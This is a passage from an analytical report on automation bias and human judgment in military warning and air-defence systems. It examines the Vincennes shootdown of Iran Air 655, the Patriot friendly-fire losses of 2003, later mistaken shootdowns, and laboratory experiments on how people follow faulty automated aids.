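| September 1983 | Only after Petrov had reported a malfunction | Yes, only five missiles |
| January 1995 | No, the rocket was real | Partly, a single missile in calm times |

The two American computer faults were the easiest to catch because they arose downstream of the sensors, so officers could check the sensors' own data. This is good evidence for giving people a second source, but weaker evidence for trusting human judgment, since the officers mainly had to notice that two displays disagreed. The alarms of 1960 and 1983 required more judgment because the sensor data itself was wrong. In 1983 Petrov had to weigh his opinion about how wars start against a display that showed no uncertainty.

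The sample of five false alarms, all of which people caught, is also small. Even if the alarms were equally difficult and independent, this record would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with people missing as many as 45 per cent of such alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,850 missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly all of them routine. Including these would make the miss rate look tiny, but dismissing a familiar reflection thousands of times shows little about how staff would handle a convincing false attack.

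A mistaken nuclear war might also have left nobody to study it. If staff fail to recognise one false alarm in 100, about 951 of every 1,000 possible histories with five serious false alarms would pass without a mistaken launch. If they fail on one in three, about 132 would. If every mistaken launch destroyed the society that made it, a historian in any surviving history would find the same record of five alarms caught out of five. Philosophers disagree about whether such a historian may count his own survival as evidence. If he may, the record favours the lower error rate by about seven to one; otherwise it favours neither. The actual strength of the evidence lies somewhere between, because some mistaken launches would have left survivors and records.

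Public records also omit many smaller alarms. NORAD kept no count of false messages from its computers and communication equipment before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought they happened two or three times a year. The public did not learn for decades about the alarm of 28 May or the false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. These gaps hide false alarms that people handled safely, as well as the dangers. The 1962 warnings are especially relevant because they came when leaders had most reason to expect an attack, and nobody launched because of them.

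Hart and Goldwater concluded that the alarms of June 1980 had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, uses their report against those who cite the alarms as near misses. Hart, Goldwater and Huessy have the better case on the facts of that month, since no sensor supported the warning and no one prepared a missile strike. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford who studied the files, argues that officials took too much comfort from those facts. They blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape and overlooked weaknesses in the design of the command system. He also thinks the same false warning might have led them to launch bombers, or worse, if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

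Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures continued after 1980 but no longer triggered alerts. This may be because a new rule required Strategic Air Command to check the sensors before alerting its bombers, though the later failures may just have been less convincing.

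## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the Airbus was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. But the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar and IFF data into tracks, had correctly recorded it climbing steadily, and the crew had this data on their consoles. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, officers rejected a wrong display because they could compare it with correct sensor data.

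Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the shootdown for the US military. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings, which are based on the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. It also includes comments by General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

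### The seven minutes

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off. One of its two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. Captain Will Rogers was following the gunboats on his screen and relied on an officer beside him for information about aircraft. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had also moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. Flight 655 left from there 27 minutes late.

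The table sets the Aegis record beside what the crew did, in local time.

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude (feet) | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The track's number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 |
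| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers decides to wait |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Late in this minute, Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:00 | 12 | 12,370 | Five seconds later, Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

Aegis received only one IFF code from the aircraft, 6760 in Mode III, a mode that both civil and military aircraft use. But that evening the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots and replying in Mode II, a military mode. The tapes showed that the aircraft's speed was 383 knots.

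Recordings of the ship's radio warnings show that some of the crew read the altitude correctly. The warnings gave it as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, and several called the aircraft an "Iranian fighter". The pilot did not answer, and Fogarty thought he was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency. The pilot's silence was therefore weak evidence of an attack, but Rogers counted it among his reasons for firing.

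At 10:21 one officer stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers first heard of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire.

### An IFF reply from the airfield

The F-14 label came from an IFF indicator that was separate from the main track data. Its operator sets a "range gate", which accepts only replies from a chosen distance. The equipment calculates distance from the time between sending a signal and receiving the reply. Excluding the transponder's own short delay, this is about 0.58 milliseconds at 47 nautical miles and about 0.49 milliseconds at 40.

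The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the gate, which set the area where the system read transponder signals, stayed over the airfield until someone moved it by hand. When Mode II code 1100 appeared, he attributed it to the airliner. American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s.

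Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Such a signal would not normally carry so far, but a layer of air near the sea was trapping radio waves that day and greatly extending their range. He could not determine which aircraft had sent the reply. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track reports around the ship, queried the airliner again and received only Mode III. By then another operator had put the F-14 label on the large screen, and nobody removed it.

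### One track number, two aircraft

The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. A nearby American frigate, USS Sides, was reporting the same aircraft as 4131, so the software merged the two tracks under the frigate's number. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who entered 4474 would then have seen that aircraft's altitude and speed instead of the airliner's.

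The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), discusses this as a possible source of the reports that the airliner was descending. He draws on *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a thesis by Dotterway, an Air Force captain. In this account, the second aircraft was landing on an American carrier, so its altitude would have been falling.

Fogarty rejected a mix-up in the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but a person could still have entered 4474 by habit. The tapes show that one operator selected 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when the aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots in the ship's later report. However, the track disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, by about the time Rogers began to hear of a descent. The tapes also do not show what he or his adviser selected on their consoles.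 The reused number may have misled one operator early on, but it less convincingly explains the repeated reports in the last half-minute.

### Altitude without a direction

The consoles showed an aircraft's current altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling. The large screens could not display live altitude at all. To tell a climb from a descent, an operator had to remember or write down an earlier reading and compare it:

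rate of climb = (later altitude − earlier altitude) / time between readings

Between 10:20 and 10:23, the airliner gained about 5,000 feet, or roughly 1,700 feet a minute. A computer can calculate this rate continuously, while a person tracking several aircraft during a gun battle can easily forget the earlier altitude.

Fogarty also suggested that the tactical information coordinator had confused range with altitude, or had called out only ranges, which others heard as altitudes. This is plausible because the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away, and the coordinator remembered giving an update at every mile from 11 inwards. A listener who heard "eleven", "ten" and "nine" could have taken them for thousands of feet. Investigators could not check this because the ship did not record the internal circuit that carried these reports.

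### Stress and expectation

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. A crew convinced that an F-14 was attacking would expect it to descend.

Consistent with this, one operator remembered the aircraft descending, from 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away to 7,800 feet when it was ten miles away. The tapes show that it climbed over the same distance, from 8,400 feet to about 12,950 feet.

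The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, also tracked the airliner. They saw it climbing, and two of them judged it to be a commercial flight, even though the Vincennes was calling it an F-14 over the radio. Their captain decided it was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. This suggests that people with similar data could reach a better judgement under less pressure. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading straight for it, so comparing the two ships cannot separate the effects of stress and expectation.

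Some of the crew's false memories may have formed after the missiles hit. An air controller remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and a range of six miles, which matches its altitude 33 seconds after impact, when it was falling into the sea. Three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending before the launch, but Crowe was not sure that they had reached it independently. If they had heard it from the coordinator, their agreement added no evidence.

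The medical experts arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty said only that distortion of this kind "may have played a major role". Ding cites later studies that blame too much information and awkward displays rather than a shared bias. Both explanations can be true, because people who cannot keep up with the data have to rely more on what they expect.

### Did the crew reject the computer's answer?

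*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how West Point cadets use algorithmic advice, presents the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion. It states that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

The official record contradicts this description, because Aegis did not identify the aircraft for the crew. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, which remained a matter for human judgment. An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing order that covered every track originating in Iran. (Crist later said that he would have this order corrected.) Aegis did hold data that pointed towards an airliner, including the steady climb and a position inside a civil air corridor. But a person had to draw that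 conclusion from the data, and Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III and followed civil routes.

The testimony of the officer advising Rogers on aircraft is better evidence of automation aversion. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Crist noted that if the officer had glanced at the console in front of him, he would have seen that the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

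The adviser trusted his colleagues' reports without checking them, which is different from seeing the computer's figure and deciding it was wrong. Nothing in his published testimony suggests that he thought Aegis was unreliable. Rogers himself paid some attention to the equipment. He held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter, though he knew an F-14 could attack with its radar off.

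### A system that worked as designed

Ding traces the accident to more than a decade earlier, when the contractor RCA was developing Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He recalls screaming at his boss about it. RCA wrote a specification and sent it to the Navy, whose representatives then came back for one meeting of a few hours. Development followed a fixed sequence, so by the time crews could try the system, it was too late to change its basic design.

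Testing had not exposed the problem either. Three weeks after the shootdown, congressional auditors reported that crews in Aegis trials could work out the direction, timing and type of the simulated threats. Ding gives this report particular weight because the auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight is less likely to have shaped their criticism.

The tapes contain another sign of a confusing interface. The officer who had to authorise the missiles pressed "engage" at least four times while the system was prompting him to select a weapon. A colleague waiting for him pressed his own request button more than 20 times. However, the authorising officer was inexperienced in that position, so poor training could also explain his mistakes.

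Fogarty judged that Aegis had "functioned as designed", but he recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the Navy to examine marking tracks as "ascending" or "descending". These proposals support Ding's main point that software can meet its specification and still fail its users.

Better displays might not have been enough. The adviser did not look at the altitude he already had, and a reading above 12,000 feet would have cast doubt on reports that the aircraft was diving, even without an arrow showing whether it was climbing or descending. A "climbing" label on the large screen would probably have been easier to notice, though Rogers was using his large screen to follow the gunboats.

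### How far automation bias explains the decision

The IFF error partly supports Kania's view that the crew trusted the ship's computers too much, because they kept a label based on a brief IFF reading after a second query did not reproduce it. But the indicator had probably displayed a genuine reply, and the supervisor mistook where it came from. No computer identified the aircraft as an F-14 or showed it descending. The case is therefore weak evidence for automation bias in the strict sense.

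It is less clear whether the errors changed the outcome. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship as hostile, and he doubted that the report of a descent was decisive. Crist thought that report "may have been pivotal". If Crowe was right, the standing order and the lack of time contributed more to the shootdown than any mistaken reading.

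Trust in Aegis may have mattered more away from the ship than aboard it. The task force commander, whose flagship was in Bahrain, agreed that the Vincennes could engage after warning the aircraft. He had no usable live data to check the identification. The Fogarty report lists the commander's confidence in Aegis among his reasons for agreeing, but he had heard the crew's interpretation over the radio, and the Aegis data contradicted it. A system's good reputation can therefore make a false report more believable even when the system has made no error.

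The case is strong evidence that people can believe something false even when their data are correct, and the mistake persisted after the pressure of combat had passed. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later noted that Crowe, in his first public account, said the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. President Reagan called the shootdown "a proper defensive action" in a statement the day it happened (Reagan Library, 1988). Navy analysts sent their first results from the ship's tapes five days later.

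## Patriot in 2003 and later mistaken shootdowns

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct computer data, but in Iraq in 2003 the error began in the computers. Twice in eleven days, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system reported an incoming missile when there was none, and its interceptors destroyed a friendly aircraft. The first shootdown killed two British airmen in a Tornado bomber, and the second killed the American pilot of a Navy F/A-18. Both look like commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice from an automated system, though the people in charge may not have meant to fire in the second case.

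### How a Tornado came to look like a missile

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles and were not generally tasked with shooting down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. Patriot's software recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought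 the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The Tornado should have replied in Mode 4, an encrypted code. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. If the Tornado's IFF had lost power altogether, those codes might not have helped.

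The software had already used the missing reply in choosing the missile label, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The crew could have mistaken the missing reply for independent confirmation of the label, and so counted the same evidence twice in deciding to fire.

A Patriot control station shows the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. This crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. They could see little of the air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture. Waiting would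 probably have helped too, because the software would have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

The Army trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had them practise recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF failure. The British board agreed that the failure contributed, but also blamed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of air routes.

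The crew relied on the label more than its reliability justified. It is harder to show that they were biased, because nothing on their screen contradicted the label and nobody had told them how unreliable it was. Ding notes in *Machine Failing* that operational testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had not corrected the fault or covered it in training.

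### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

This ratio limits how much a missing IFF reply can show. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to reply (an invented figure) and that missiles never reply. By Bayes' rule, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 20, which raises them from 1 to 4,000 to only 1 to 200. For even odds, the flight path would have to be 200 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF. Broad criteria are unlikely to separate the two that well. The people who set the criteria before the war could have done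 this calculation, which a crew with a minute to act could not.

The number of batteries added to the danger. With about 60 in the field and 41,000 friendly flights, there were up to 2.5 million possible pairings of a battery with a flight. If each pairing carried a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken launch, two or three such launches would be expected. The true number of pairings was lower because no battery could observe every flight, but the Defense Science Board also pointed out that very rare failures were enough to kill friendly crews.

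It also found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and described the lack of resolve to fix it as puzzling. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not reliably share their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Army ran Patriot largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft.

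Patriot did well against the Iraqi missiles it was deployed to stop. The board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or loss of life. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements, nearly a fifth, were against friendly aircraft.

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala as he was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that, in his last e-mail home, White had listed avoiding American Patriots among his main concerns.

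The two accounts of what happened are Central Command's summary of its investigation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), and Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the shootdowns, Hawley led the Army's study of how to keep Patriot operators alert.

| | Central Command's summary | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operators see? | White's aircraft, which they took for a missile | A false missile track caused by radar interference |
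| Who chose to fire? | The command centre ordered two missiles launched | Nobody; the system fired when its launchers became ready |
| Why did the F/A-18 get hit? | It was the target | The interceptor's own seeker found it while looking for a missile |

According to the official summary, one battery reported a missile, and the command centre designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile apparently heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The summary does not explain how they mistook an aircraft for something much faster.

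Ding suggests that interference between radars may have caused the track. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like the paths of ballistic missiles. A stray pulse can give a radar a false distance, as the moon's echo did at Thule in 1960. If the apparent delay between pulse and echo shrinks by ten microseconds every second (an invented figure), the false object seems to approach at 1,500 metres a second, a plausible speed for a missile. If interference between the two batteries did cause the track, the second report only weakly confirmed the first, because both came from the same fault.

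According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again after the Tornado shootdown, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. He either did not know it would do this or forgot in the rush.

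If this account is right, automation bias explains only part of the accident. The director took the track seriously enough to prepare to fire, which was reasonable if a missile might be seconds away. He did not accept a recommendation to launch, because the system did not prompt him for a decision. The safeguard meant to add human judgment failed because the order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire.

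Investigators also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not destroyed the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures but gave no further detail. Central Command said in December 2004 that it would not discipline anyone.

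The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask for permission. By chance, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Crews who trusted the system without question

Hawley traces the crews' trust to decisions the Army had made long before the war. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear attack, hitting a friendly aircraft mattered much less than firing too late. Patriot worked in lower, busier airspace, where the same logic was "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

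In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. According to Hawley, the Army was pleased with Patriot and became complacent. It then put less experienced people in the crews and gave them less training, although supervising an automated system can demand more expertise than operating a manual one. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers' skills at tracking other air traffic had deteriorated because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

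Training consisted largely of drills that operators passed by completing the procedure, so they could pass without learning when to doubt a classification. Long, quiet watches also made it hard to stay alert. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence school, asked how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that with an inadequately trained crew the system is in practice fully automatic.

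His argument has an advantage over most explanations of accidents because he made much of it beforehand, in an unpublished 1992 paper that set out the dangers. After the war, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

Some Patriot crews distrusted their screens. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery, described operators seeing tracks for missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), he recalls them wondering whether a target was "a figment of a computer's imagination". The Register (2004) quotes another account, in which a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" But operators who distrust the screen still need a way to tell which tracks are false, and the crew that fired on the Tornado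 lacked the communications and training to do so.

### Ding's reply: the design came first

Ding accepts that the crews were inexperienced and relied too much on the computer, but doubts that better crews would have made much difference. With a faulty IFF and perhaps a minute to act, even an expert would have had little evidence for overruling the computer's label. He thinks the important mistakes were made years earlier, as with Aegis, because Raytheon and the Army didn't test Patriot's design on users until it was too late to change much.

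Some of the faults were well known. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft often enough that pilots feared flying near the batteries. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, causing no casualties.

An earlier Patriot failure is even stronger evidence for Ding's view, because no operator could have spotted it on the screen. In February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A small rounding error in Patriot's clock had grown the longer the system ran. Congressional auditors found that after 100 hours the clock was off by about a third of a second, enough to make the system look for the Scud more than half a kilometre from the missile's actual position. Specialists had already written a correction, but it had not been a priority because they did not expect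 crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

Ding relies heavily on Hawley's work, and both criticise a development process in which users' experience arrives too late. They disagree mainly about whether a better crew could have saved the Tornado. The British board's findings partly support both. A crew trained to hold fire might have seen the label change. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the battery lacked the information needed to recognise a friendly aircraft. Tighter criteria would probably have kept the label from appearing. In the Tornado case, Ding therefore better explains why the error arose, and Hawley better explains why nobody challenged it.

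The two explanations are harder to separate for the F/A-18. White might have survived if there had been a clear warning that readying a launcher would fire it, or if the director had thoroughly understood the automatic mode.

### Why the Army and Navy used similar systems differently

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have similar levels of automation, and both can fire without further human action. But Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services taught their people to rely on automation to very different degrees.

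| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Army guidance made automatic engagement the default | Sailors could identify tracks by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Checking a track | Crews learned to trust the system's classification | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors took part |
| Emphasis in training | Speed and repeated drills | Equipment can fail, and the crew is responsible |

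Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human. The comparison is useful because it separates the equipment from the rules for using it. Semi-automatic mode did not guarantee an independent decision. They write that in some of the 2003 incidents, a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

The Navy's approach is not necessarily safer. Nobody has published comparable error rates, and the services faced different threats. The Vincennes, whose crew overlooked correct data, also used the Navy's Aegis system.

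The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control, which makes sense when missiles are rare and friendly aircraft are common. During a large salvo, however, operators who insist on checking every track could let missiles through. Hawley agrees and supports heavy automation for such attacks. He says the Army came to accept after 2003 that the system could be wrong, and taught trainees to question its classifications. But as late as 2017, operators were making similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script.

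### Flight 752 and a misaligned launcher

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had taken off from Tehran minutes earlier. All 176 people on board died. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had left its airspace open to airliners.

Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a mistake in setting up the launcher. After moving it, the crew had not realigned its sense of north, so every direction it displayed was wrong by more than 100 degrees:

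displayed bearing = true bearing + alignment error

With an error of 105 degrees, an aircraft to the south-east (135 degrees) would appear to the south-west (240 degrees). The airliner, climbing away from the airport, therefore seemed to approach from a direction where the operator did not expect civil traffic. He tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. According to the Iranian account, he then fired without the required permission.

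Automation bias has not been shown to be a cause of the shootdown. The operator had good reason to think that his equipment was pointing the right way, and in that sense a wrong display misled him. But people had set the computer's reference incorrectly, and the operator himself judged the target a threat. The misalignment also does not explain why he fired without permission. Canadian investigators concluded in 2021 that Iran had not backed up important parts of its account, though they found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated.

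### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 as the jet returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with missiles and drones, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed.

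The Navy published its investigation a year later. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators found rushed training and failed equipment had contributed over a long period. They also judged the captain's decision to fire wrong, given all the information available to him. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the British board thought the crew lacked the information they needed.

Equipment that fails to identify a friendly aircraft can contribute to its loss even if no one trusts the equipment too much. Investigators would have to establish that the crew accepted a computer's label over better evidence to show automation bias. Their published conclusions put more weight on the crew's poor grasp of the situation. The Gettysburg is an Aegis ship, so its crew's mistake is further evidence that the Navy's emphasis on human judgment does not reliably protect friendly aircraft.

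### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15Es crashed in Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. This might suggest another error by a ground-based system such as Patriot.

Sources later told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, one at each of the three U.S. F-15Es. Ryan wrote in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that surface-based weapons were no longer the main explanation, but that officials had not publicly confirmed the new explanation. Zougla's Greek-language news report, *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, said that Reuters could not independently verify the account.

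By September, Congressional Research Service data listed three of the four F-15Es lost in the campaign as friendly-fire losses (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). Experts who studied images of the incident thought a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. The reasons for the misidentification remained partly unexplained.

Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian report drawing on the Journal's sources, says Kuwaiti forces were on their highest alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when the jets appeared on radar. This hints at a possible role for automation, but nothing published so far shows that it caused the shootdown. If software labelled the jets hostile and the pilot relied on that label, the case would resemble the Tornado's. Automation may have had little to do with the loss if a controller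 applied the label or the pilot misidentified the jets himself.

Central Command has since opened another inquiry in the region, into whether friendly fire brought down an American F-16 that crashed into the Strait of Hormuz, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). To judge what part automation played in either case, investigators would need to establish who or what first labelled the aircraft hostile and what else the person who fired could see.

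## Experiments on automation bias in military tasks

After a shootdown, investigators have to reconstruct what each person could see and how far a computer's label swayed them. Experimenters choose the label and the evidence in advance, so they can give people wrong advice alongside correct evidence, count how many follow the advice, and compare them with people who had no automated aid. Most participants so far have been students or members of the public, doing tasks much simpler than judging a missile warning.

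### Students who knew the aid could be wrong

The early experiments were in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

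Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

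Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each error by checking the gauges or map. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

This is strong evidence of automation bias in the strict sense, because the students knew which source to believe when the two disagreed. They also underrated the aid, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when 94 per cent were, so people can evidently follow a machine's instructions even when they underestimate its accuracy. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect correlation). Those who thought it gave more wrong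 instructions tended to make fewer errors, though they may have noticed its mistakes because they were already checking.

In the experiment Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, and students without it to about 84. The aid added roughly 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly but led to about six fewer on the other 12. The paper's summary states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which was true only of the events the aid got wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the results as cause for alarm about cockpit design.

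From these figures one can estimate how bad the aid would have to be before students were better off without it. Let *f* be the share of events it gets wrong. It gained students 0.127 correct responses for each event it handled properly and lost them 0.516 for each event it did not, so the gains and losses cancel when:

0.127 × (1 − *f*) = 0.516 × *f*, or *f* ≈ 0.20

If students behaved the same way with a worse aid, the aid would stop helping once it got about one event in five wrong. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. In missile warning, accepting one false warning of attack could outweigh any number of correct routine responses, so an aid that improves average accuracy could still be dangerous.

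Skitka then tested ways to reduce the errors on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Telling students they must verify the instructions did not significantly help either. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

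The result for pairs suggests that a second officer may not catch what the first one misses, although the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and was watching the same screen as the first. An officer who telephones a radar site gets information that is not on his screen, which is a better check than having a second person watch it.

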